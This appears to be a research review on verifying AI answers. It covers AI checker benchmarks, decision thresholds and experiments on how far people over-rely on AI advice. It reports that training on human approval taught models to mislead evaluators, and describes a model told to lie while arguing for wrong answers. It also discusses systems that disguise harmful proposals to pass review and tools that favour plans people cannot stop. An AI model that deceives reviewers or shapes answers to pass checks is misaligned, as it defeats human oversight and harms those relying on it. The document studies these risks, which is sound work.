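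An engineer can check a bridge design by going through its calculations one at a time. But two calculations can each be correct and still assume different weights for the same deck, so the engineer also has to check that the calculations fit together. Small error rates add up too. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each part is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, finding the faulty part may be a large project in itself. Inspection also can't supply information that the answer leaves out. Someone reading a biology paper can look for signs of invented data, but a paper with no such signs may still report a false result.

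Some answers can be checked only by waiting. A school that follows advice to change how it teaches reading can look at test scores a year later, but without similar classes that kept the old method, it can't tell whether the new one caused any difference. If the advice was bad, the results also come too late to help the first pupils.

A user who has a correct prediction of the results still has to decide whether to want them. Wentworth asks which fridge would be best for him according to his own long-term values. A formal proof would not settle this, because he could not tell whether it described his values correctly. One commenter noted that more computing power would not help either, since nobody has written the question down precisely enough for a computer to work on. Another argued that people find it much easier to say whether a situation suits them than to bring about a good one. If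 so, a user could react to a concrete description of each outcome. But this would check only the user's present reaction, and even people who have moved to another country can remain unsure for years whether they chose well.

### Models that check models

Inspecting long answers is slow, so developers increasingly use other AI models to do it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on difficult mathematics. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions and had three leading models of the time write solutions step by step. Mathematical experts who had the official answers then marked the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. The marking took more than 500 hours, an average of over two and a half hours per solution.

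The experts judged 58% of the steps correct. A model that approved everything would therefore agree with them 58% of the time while catching no errors. To avoid rewarding this, Pandit and colleagues used the score

2rw / (r + w),

where r is the share of correct steps that a checker accepts and w is the share of wrong steps that it catches. Approving everything scores zero. Of the 29 models they tested as checkers, GPT-5 did best with 85.8%, while GPT-4.1 scored 24.7%. The average of r and w for GPT-4.1 was 56.2%, which together with its score implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Other weak checkers failed in the same way. A user who relied on one would see very few false refusals and a great many false acceptances.

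The open model gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 61.5% to 74.6% when it reasoned for longer, but taking a majority vote among several hurried judgements from a smaller model barely helped. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors by the weakest of the three solvers more easily than errors by the stronger ones. This is a concern for anyone checking a very capable system, since its remaining mistakes may be the hardest to see.

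Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own work. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model needs only a little skill at spotting errors to get this result. If it wrote 60% of its steps correctly and then approved all of them, it would already judge 60% correctly.

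Stronger evidence comes from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, the other seven tried to answer it, and the model that wrote the question looked for errors in their answers. The paper used a later model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. Models that could solve few of the problems could still criticise answers well. GPT-5.4 judged 16% of the worst model's answers correct and 99% of the best model's, but every model's critiques agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts between 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 may share some blind spots with the models it judged, so the true figures could be lower.

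### Where human checking runs out

Marro and colleagues designed their experiment for a future in which experts can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers or assess whole solutions. They call this the post-comprehension regime. They argue that formal verification would not remove the difficulty, because people would still have to understand what the tools do and whether the problem was properly specified.

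One proposal is for people to judge specific alleged errors instead of certifying whole answers. Other models search for errors, and a person upholds each allegation, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. For example, the person might decide only whether a counterexample refutes one step of a 50-page proof. In an experiment with this method, the critic and the model that wrote the answer could first debate the allegation, and human judges decided the cases on which a panel of models disagreed. Even GPT-3.5, the weakest model, usually reached the same verdicts as the human judges on these narrow claims.

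An upheld error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer may also be wrong when the critics who examined it found no error. Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, each pair responding to the same question. In 160 pairs, about 4%, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. The rate was 0.4% or less between the strongest models, which they read as a sign that fewer errors will go undetected as models improve. But strong models might also agree because they make the same mistakes, which counting contradictions would not reveal.

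The method depends on errors that a critic can point to and a person can recognise. For example, a critic can often refute a false mathematical claim with a counterexample, but can't do the same for bad advice to leave a job. Marro and colleagues accept that people may one day be unable to judge even the narrow claims in mathematics, and they have no method for that case.

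## How sure should a person be before acting?

A user who has made every available check may still have an answer that is only probably right. Whether that is good enough depends on what they could gain or lose. A 95% chance of being right is plenty for a soup recipe but far too low for advice that two cleaning products are safe to mix.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose acting on an answer brings a gain G if the answer is good and a loss L if it is bad, while declining brings nothing either way. If p is the probability that the answer is good, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

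p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting, the probability above which acting beats not acting. If the gain G and the loss L are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%.

The best-known version comes from medicine. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it for a doctor who has no more tests to order and must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the formula above.

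Both quantities are differences between the outcomes of acting and not acting. If the family with the damp wall rejects the answer "it is condensation", they will pay, say, $3,000 for the injection, so G is $3,000. If they accept the answer and it is wrong, the timber rots, which might cost them $9,000 more than injecting now. They should act on the answer if they are more than 75% sure of it.

The threshold for acting rises quickly as the possible loss grows relative to the gain. Suppose a water company asks a question-answering system for ways to run its treatment plant more cheaply. If a good proposal saves $10,000 and a harmful one costs $500,000, the company should be at least 500/510, or about 98%, sure that a proposal is good before acting on it.

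Designers of automatic checkers must also decide how sure to be before accepting an answer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs of olympiad problems and accepts one only if its checking models approve it in all 16 judgements. The designers chose this strict rule because accepting an invalid proof ends the search, whereas rejecting a valid one only delays it. An independent jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that passed.

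A strict rule can also do damage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a software agent that had one attempt at each bug. Submitting only the fixes that a checker rated above 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The test scored a bad fix the same as no fix, so L was zero and the threshold for submitting should have been zero too.

### Which errors get through

Suppose the water company's system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are harmful. Following them all would lose money, because only 95% are good and the threshold is 98%. The company therefore has engineers review each proposal, and they approve 95% of the good ones. Whether the company should act on the approved proposals depends on how many harmful ones the engineers also approve.

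| | Engineers pass 10% of harmful proposals | Engineers pass 90% of harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals passed | 902.5 | 902.5 |
| Harmful proposals passed | 5 | 45 |
| Share of passed proposals that are good | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| Result of acting on all passed proposals | gain of $6.5 million | loss of $13.5 million |

The engineers might catch 90% of the harmful proposals if these were honest mistakes, but only 10% if the system had shaped them to look good. The company should act in the first case but not in the second, even though the number of harmful proposals is the same and the engineers judge good proposals equally well. The approval rate gives little warning of the difference, because the engineers approve 91% of all proposals when the harmful ones are honest mistakes and 95% when they are disguised, which makes the dangerous system look slightly better.

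Odds make the calculation easier. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. The engineers' approval multiplies the odds by 9.5 when they pass 10% of harmful proposals, but by only 1.06 when they pass 90%. The company starts with odds of 19 to 1 and needs 50 to 1, so approval must multiply the odds by at least 2.6. This means the engineers can pass at most 36% of harmful proposals.

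Wrong answers can become harder to catch even when no one disguises them. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on a fixed set of tests, using a larger set to check which were correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the fixed tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. In a separate set of one model's mathematics answers, a third of the wrong ones were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

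*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 15 checking models and 15 answering models. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot, and strong models do so less often. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared explanations from seven models and found that those from the most accurate models tended to be the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

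Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which can offset this. If a better system made only ten harmful proposals but the engineers approved half of them, five would get through, as before. But the company can't assume that a pass rate measured on last year's system still holds after an upgrade.

### Advice selected to pass review

When a system keeps trying until an answer passes a check, more wrong answers get through. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to re-examine mathematics answers that an automatic checker had approved. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that had taken the model one or two attempts, 35% of those that had taken three or four, and 49% of those that had taken five to eight. A model that keeps failing at a problem probably can't solve it, so an attempt that finally passes is more likely to be a wrong answer that the checker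 missed.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) responds to Karnofsky's proposal for a tool that only reports which actions score highest. He imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying out this plan itself, but a tool would not rank it highly, because people would become suspicious after the first two deaths and abandon the plan before it achieved anything. The plans at the top of the tool's list would be ones that people can't stop once they have begun. Armstrong thinks these would most likely be plans that people don't want to stop until it is too late, even if the tool has no aim of deceiving anyone.

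A commenter objected that this assumes the tool is trying to get people to follow its plans, when it only reports the plans' scores. Google Maps, for example, does not rank a route higher for being more persuasive to drivers.

Another commenter replied that it depends on how the program calculates the scores. People's reactions affect a plan's score if the program predicts what will happen after they read the plan, but not if it assumes they will carry it out exactly as written. Designers have a reason to include these reactions, because a plan that works only if nobody loses patience with it is often a bad plan. Including them also prevents a plan that everyone would reject on sight from getting the highest score.

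The objection succeeds for a route planner but is weaker for a system trained on people's approval, because that training can favour persuasive answers even if nothing in the system ranks plans by how people will react. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could get worse over time. A tired reviewer approves explanations as long as they are fluent. If developers count those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, and the reviewers pay even less attention.

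Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on approval has this effect. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of their mistakes:

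- For answers, the share of wrong ones that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.
- For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to be the cause.

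An increase of this size could reverse a decision. If the evaluators had accepted every correct program, their approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by at most 3.4 (1/0.296) before the training and 2.1 (1/0.479) after it. The water company needs a factor of 2.6, which is below the first limit but above the second. The models were small and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

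### What a check is worth

A perfect check always shows whether an answer is good. If a user would otherwise decline to act, the check lets them get the gain G whenever the answer is good, so it is worth pG. If they would otherwise act, it lets them avoid the loss L whenever the answer is bad, so it is worth (1 − p)L.

When harmful proposals are honest mistakes, the water company would act on whatever its engineers pass, and a perfect check on one of these proposals is worth 0.55% of $500,000, or about $2,800. When harmful proposals are disguised, the company would decline, and the check is worth 95.3% of $10,000, or about $9,500. A check is worth most when p is at the threshold, where its value is GL/(G + L), or about $9,800 here, so the company should never pay more than that to check one proposal.

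An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one, and it is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. The engineers' review is worth nothing when harmful proposals are disguised, because an approval raises the company's confidence only from 95% to 95.3%, and the company would decline at either level.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, show how much the threshold for acting can matter when experts check an AI system. They combined an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists, and varied how harmful they assumed each of the two errors to be, which changes the threshold. In the tenth of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision 11% of the time with a threshold of 50%, and 97% of the time with a threshold of 83%. The radiologists'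 readings were the same in both calculations, but they rarely moved the probability past the higher threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended their earlier model to tests by giving doctors two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the higher one, treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only in between. For a perfect check that costs c, the range is

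c/G < p < 1 − c/L.

If checking a proposal costs $1,000, the water company should check whenever p is between 10% and 99.8%. The range is wide because one harmful proposal costs so much.

Checks also take time. Suppose a proposal would save only $7,000 if the company waited for the result. When harmful proposals are honest mistakes, the company would otherwise act at once, so waiting costs it $3,000 on nearly every proposal to avoid an average loss of $2,800. It should skip the check. When harmful proposals are disguised, it would otherwise decline, so a check that costs nothing but time still brings in about $6,700 on average. (A small, reversible trial can reduce the cost of waiting.)

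Good advice can make final decisions worse if it leads people to check less. Suppose a perfect check costs $3,000 and the company has no engineers to review proposals. When each proposal has a 95% chance of being good, a check is worth $9,500, so the company checks all 1,000 proposals and no harmful one goes ahead. Now suppose the company gets a free review that passes 95% of good proposals and 10% of harmful ones. Checking an approved proposal is then worth only $2,800, so the company checks only those that failed the review, and five harmful proposals go ahead. The company makes $6.7 million instead of $6.5 million because it spends less on checks, but residents who drink the water might prefer the old arrangement.

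Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study when this can happen. They judge only the final decision, not the cost of checking, because the decision-maker often bears that cost privately and others can't easily observe it. In their model, people can buy any amount of checking, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. They prove that advice can make decisions worse on average when there are three possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, such as "good" and "harmful". For example, a doctor may have to tell apart patients whom a treatment would help greatly, help slightly or harm. Advice may make the doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the choice. The water company's check can do harm with only two states because the company has to buy all of it or none.

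### When to follow an adviser one distrusts

The threshold can also be very low. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, imagine a player who may open one of N doors without knowing which one hides a prize. An adviser knows where the prize is but may want the player to lose. Guessing wins with probability 1/N, while following the adviser wins whenever the adviser is friendly. The player should therefore follow the advice if the adviser has more than a 1/N chance of being friendly. With 100 doors, a 2% chance is enough, because following the advice then doubles the player's chance of winning from 1% to 2%.

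The general formula gives the same result. Good advice raises the chance of winning from 1/N to 1, so G is 1 − 1/N. Bad advice lowers it from 1/N to 0, so L is 1/N. Therefore, L/(G + L) is 1/N.

Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a chess player in a nearly hopeless position, who has little to lose by listening. But this reasoning holds only if the user is right that things can't get much worse. An unproven drug could take away several good months from a patient with an incurable illness, even if the patient may seem to have nothing to lose by trying it.

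A hostile adviser who always named a useless door would help the player, who could rule that door out, so the adviser would do better to name the right door occasionally. Friendly advisers have a problem too, because the best chess moves can look strange to people and a deceptive adviser can say anything a friendly one can, as Miller and colleagues note. Economists call such messages, which are free to send and which the listener cannot verify, cheap talk. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, both end up no better or worse off than if the adviser had babbled.

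Most advisers share some of the user's interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey. Suppose the right amount to spend on a repair is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The builder knows the amount but wants the customer to spend $100 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the builder would add $100 to each one. If the customer subtracted $100, the builder would add $200. The customer therefore can't believe an exact figure, but can believe "small job" or "large job" if the dividing line is $300. After hearing "small job", the customer spends $150, the middle of that range, and after hearing "large job", $650. When the right amount is $300, the builder wants the customer to spend $400, which is equally far from both. The builder prefers $150 for smaller jobs and $650 for larger ones, so has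 nothing to gain by lying.

If the builder wanted only $20 extra, the customer could believe a statement of which range the answer fell in, with as many as five ranges to choose from. If the builder wanted $250 extra or more, the customer could not believe any such statement. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in general, such an adviser effectively reports only which part of the range the truth lies in, and that advice can be more informative when the adviser's interests are closer to the customer's. A cleverer adviser would face the same limit, because the builder in the example already knows the exact answer.

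*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the listener can verify the adviser's claims, so the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a customer who can measure the damp doesn't need to trust the builder's reading, but the builder may still fail to mention a cheaper repair.

### What the formula leaves out

Users often don't know the probability they need for the formula. The water company has to distinguish proposals that are 97% likely to be good from ones that are 99% likely, and few people can judge that finely. Its engineers may also not know how many disguised proposals they would miss. If the company is unsure whether the harmful proposals are honest mistakes or disguised, it can average the two results in the table. Acting is then worthwhile only if the chance that they are disguised is below about 33%. But this replaces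 one unknown probability with another, and a good record on earlier proposals is little help in estimating it if the system behaves differently when the stakes are higher.

G and L must also be in the same units. Djulbegovic and colleagues let each patient decide how much weight to give the harm of treatment. Suppose a disease causes a serious clot in 10% of untreated patients, a drug halves that risk, and the drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of people who take it. A patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should take the drug if the chance of having the disease is above 0.01/(0.5 × 0.1), or 20%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 40%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that doctors have not widely used the original model because its thresholds often seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice.

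When one decision affects many people, they may not agree on how much weight to give a possible harm. The water company counts a harmful proposal as a loss of $500,000. A parent who lives nearby might put the harm at $2 million, which raises the threshold from 98% to 99.5%. The two could agree that a proposal is 99% likely to be safe and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Someone who thinks no saving could justify any risk to a child's health has a threshold of 100%, which no uncertain answer can meet.

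## How well do people judge answers while they are using the system?

The water company example used invented pass rates for the engineers. Researchers have measured real ones by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording which advice they follow.

### Measuring reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They define appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. But accepting one wrong answer does not show that a user relied too much, because someone who sensibly acts on every answer that is at least 75% likely to be right will sometimes act on a wrong one. A more useful definition of over-reliance is following advice more often than its quality warrants,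 which can be detected only over many answers.

Reliance also differs from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while reliance is what people do. Someone can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice.

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the advice and may then change the answer. The informative cases are those where the person and the adviser disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two common scores for these cases: how often people give up a wrong answer when the advice is right, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Suppose someone disagrees with an adviser on 20 questions, and the adviser is right on 12 of them and the person on the other 8. If the person switches on 9 of the 12 and 6 of the 8, the scores are 75% and 25%. This person switches three-quarters of the time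 whether the advice is right or wrong, so the first score alone would make their judgment look better than it is.

Some studies use looser measures. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, counts a person as over-relying on the AI whenever both get a question wrong. This measure can count people as over-relying even if they saw no AI advice.

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice,

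(F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who guesses 20, hears 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust to an adviser's quality. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The instructions included a warning that the adviser might be wrong.

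In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. After each conversation, some participants got feedback telling them the right answer. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

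| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants, all undergraduates. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment. The 61% who switched is therefore less alarming than it looks, but these participants had just seen the adviser get all four earlier answers wrong. The conversations also didn't make people more accurate. In the first experiment, 51% had the fifth question right beforehand and 47% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 21%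 to 76%.

Experiment 3 was a harder test, in which the researchers randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each participant had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it does not show that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive.

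The 67% who gave way all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They had correctly learned from feedback that the adviser had been right four times, and this made them easier to mislead than people who had received no feedback, 38% of whom gave way. Feedback protects people from a consistently bad adviser, but it makes them more vulnerable to one that gives good answers until it has a reason not to.

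People sometimes noticed bad advice but still followed it. In Experiment 2, participants rated the consistently wrong adviser as wrong more often than they did the consistently right one, yet followed both equally. In Experiment 1, participants rated the consistently wrong adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice on the fifth question.

Participants also could not tell mistakes from deception. After Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that the adviser's wrong statements were errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the consistently wrong adviser, the average ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for instruction, although all its wrong answers came from its instructions. A user who mistakes deception for error may choose the wrong remedy, such as asking the same system to check its work.

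### Human advisers, and when the truth has an advantage

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Of the 386 participants recruited online, 263 made the decisions and the others played advisers. Everyone who made decisions got feedback. Over the five questions, they settled on the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. They already favored the AI on the first question, before any adviser had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI advisers and lose that trust when they see errors.

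A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But these advisers were ordinary participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned them, so the experiment does not show how GPT-5 would compare with a physics teacher. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they were defending a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, such as "The helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity."

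Conversation would give users some protection if right answers were easier to defend than wrong ones. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that was not quite statistically significant. When Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments, right answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50% confident at the start and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were confidently right and kept their answers.

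This protection is weakest where users most need it, since people usually ask about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who reported expertise in the subject were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoyed effortful thinking were. Flattery was the adviser tactic most consistently associated with success, but the researchers did not vary it at random, so they cannot say that it caused the success.

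### Giving up "I don't know"

The participants in those experiments had to choose one of two answers. In real life people can also suspend judgement, declining to answer because they do not know enough. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how access to AI advice affects this choice. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

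In the first experiment, participants without AI suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the corresponding figures were 44% and 3%. Across all groups not paid for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which rose with AI access from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 among participants not paid for accuracy.

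Answering everything made sense in those unpaid groups, because a wrong answer cost no more than "I don't know". The last three experiments therefore also included groups that earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. That puts the threshold for acting at 50%. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question, the results were:

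- Without AI, payment raised suspended judgement from 32% to 41% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 27%.
- With AI, payment raised suspended judgement from 2% to 8% and right answers from 11% to 16%. People also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

Paying people helped only a little. Paid participants without AI were right on about 46% of the questions they chose to answer, which is close to the break-even point. Based on these averages, they lost about 3 cents over the six questions. Paid participants with AI were right on 17% of the questions they answered and lost about 36 cents. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines, and the rate at which people suspended judgement fell by just as much.

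Choosing questions that the model gets wrong rules out better information as the reason people answered more. With good advice, that reason could not be separated from the effect of seeing an answer on the screen. The drop in accuracy, however, follows almost automatically from the choice of questions, so it doesn't measure how often AI misleads people in general. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly.

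The design also cannot show that participants were being unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". The tool was unreliable, but participants got no feedback from which they could have learned this, and someone whose assistant is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a turtle. The payments do show that many people greatly overestimated the chance that the advice was right, and that the prospect of losing money only partly corrected this. No one has yet tested whether people suspend judgement as rarely when the advice is usually right. If they do, the habit would often be harmless.

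### Pay, feedback and time pressure

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer half the time and the tempting wrong one the other half, each with a short explanation.

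In the first study, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The average is about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly more good than harm. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. A person's acceptance of an answer therefore multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.16, while the water company needed its engineers' approval to multiply them by 2.6. The puzzles were a severe test, though, because their wrong answers tempt people even without a chatbot.

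In a later study of 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither pay nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The odds that a chatbot answer was right were 1.6 times as high among the answers they accepted as among all the answers they saw.

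Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so their study cannot separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues offered pay without feedback and found a modest improvement, while Jones and colleagues gave feedback without pay and found a large change in which advisers people followed. Feedback probably caused much of the effect that Shaw and Nave found, though the studies' tasks differ too much to compare the results directly.

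In another of Shaw and Nave's studies, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it did not make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). Because hurried people were worse at solving the puzzles themselves, they had more to gain from right advice. Under the time limit, participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 12.1% of those on which it was set to be wrong. Those who hardly used it solved 34.0%.

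Trained professionals show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI program. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

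The time limit did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure. The study had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a moderate rise in reversals. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier studies found conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automated advice. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

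### Explanations and training on approval

In two recent studies, explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with an AI rather than helping them find its mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and that the difference was larger when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Explanations made them follow the AI more often, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their decisions became no more accurate overall. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect.

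Training models on human approval could make this worse, as the 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues seemed to show. Later work casts doubt on how much their result reveals about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiments' code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages. A system trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

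Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model's score rising at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had also cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions. They still accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. But the increases Wen and colleagues measured are probably larger than they would be for a system that has the information it needs.

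### Refusing good advice

For a long time, research on advice focused more on people who ignore it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice, although moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is honest and independent of that estimate. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate.

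Under-reliance also appears in experiments better known for showing over-reliance. On the last question of the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who were wrong rejected GPT-5's right answer 22% of the time. In Experiment 3, some participants saw a one-line statement of the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation. Without feedback, this line changed the minds of 25% of people who were confidently wrong and 32% of people who were confidently right. Conversation raised these figures to 81% and 48%. It therefore prevented far more rejections of right answers than it added acceptances of wrong ones, at least with an adviser that was right as often as it was wrong.

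Which error is more common depends on how often the system is right. Suppose the people in Shaw and Nave's first study consulted a system that gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If they followed right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would reject about 69 right answers and accept about 40 wrong ones. They would make more false refusals than false acceptances, even though they would accept most of the wrong answers. The false acceptances could still do more damage, as they would for the water company.

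### From quizzes to real decisions

None of these participants had to live with the results of the advice. The undergraduates in the experiments by Jones and colleagues earned nothing for being right, and in the first experiment their conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Even the pathologists did an online exercise without patients. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. People with more at stake may take more care, as the payments of a few cents suggest, but we can't infer from such small payments what someone would do when choosing a cancer treatment.

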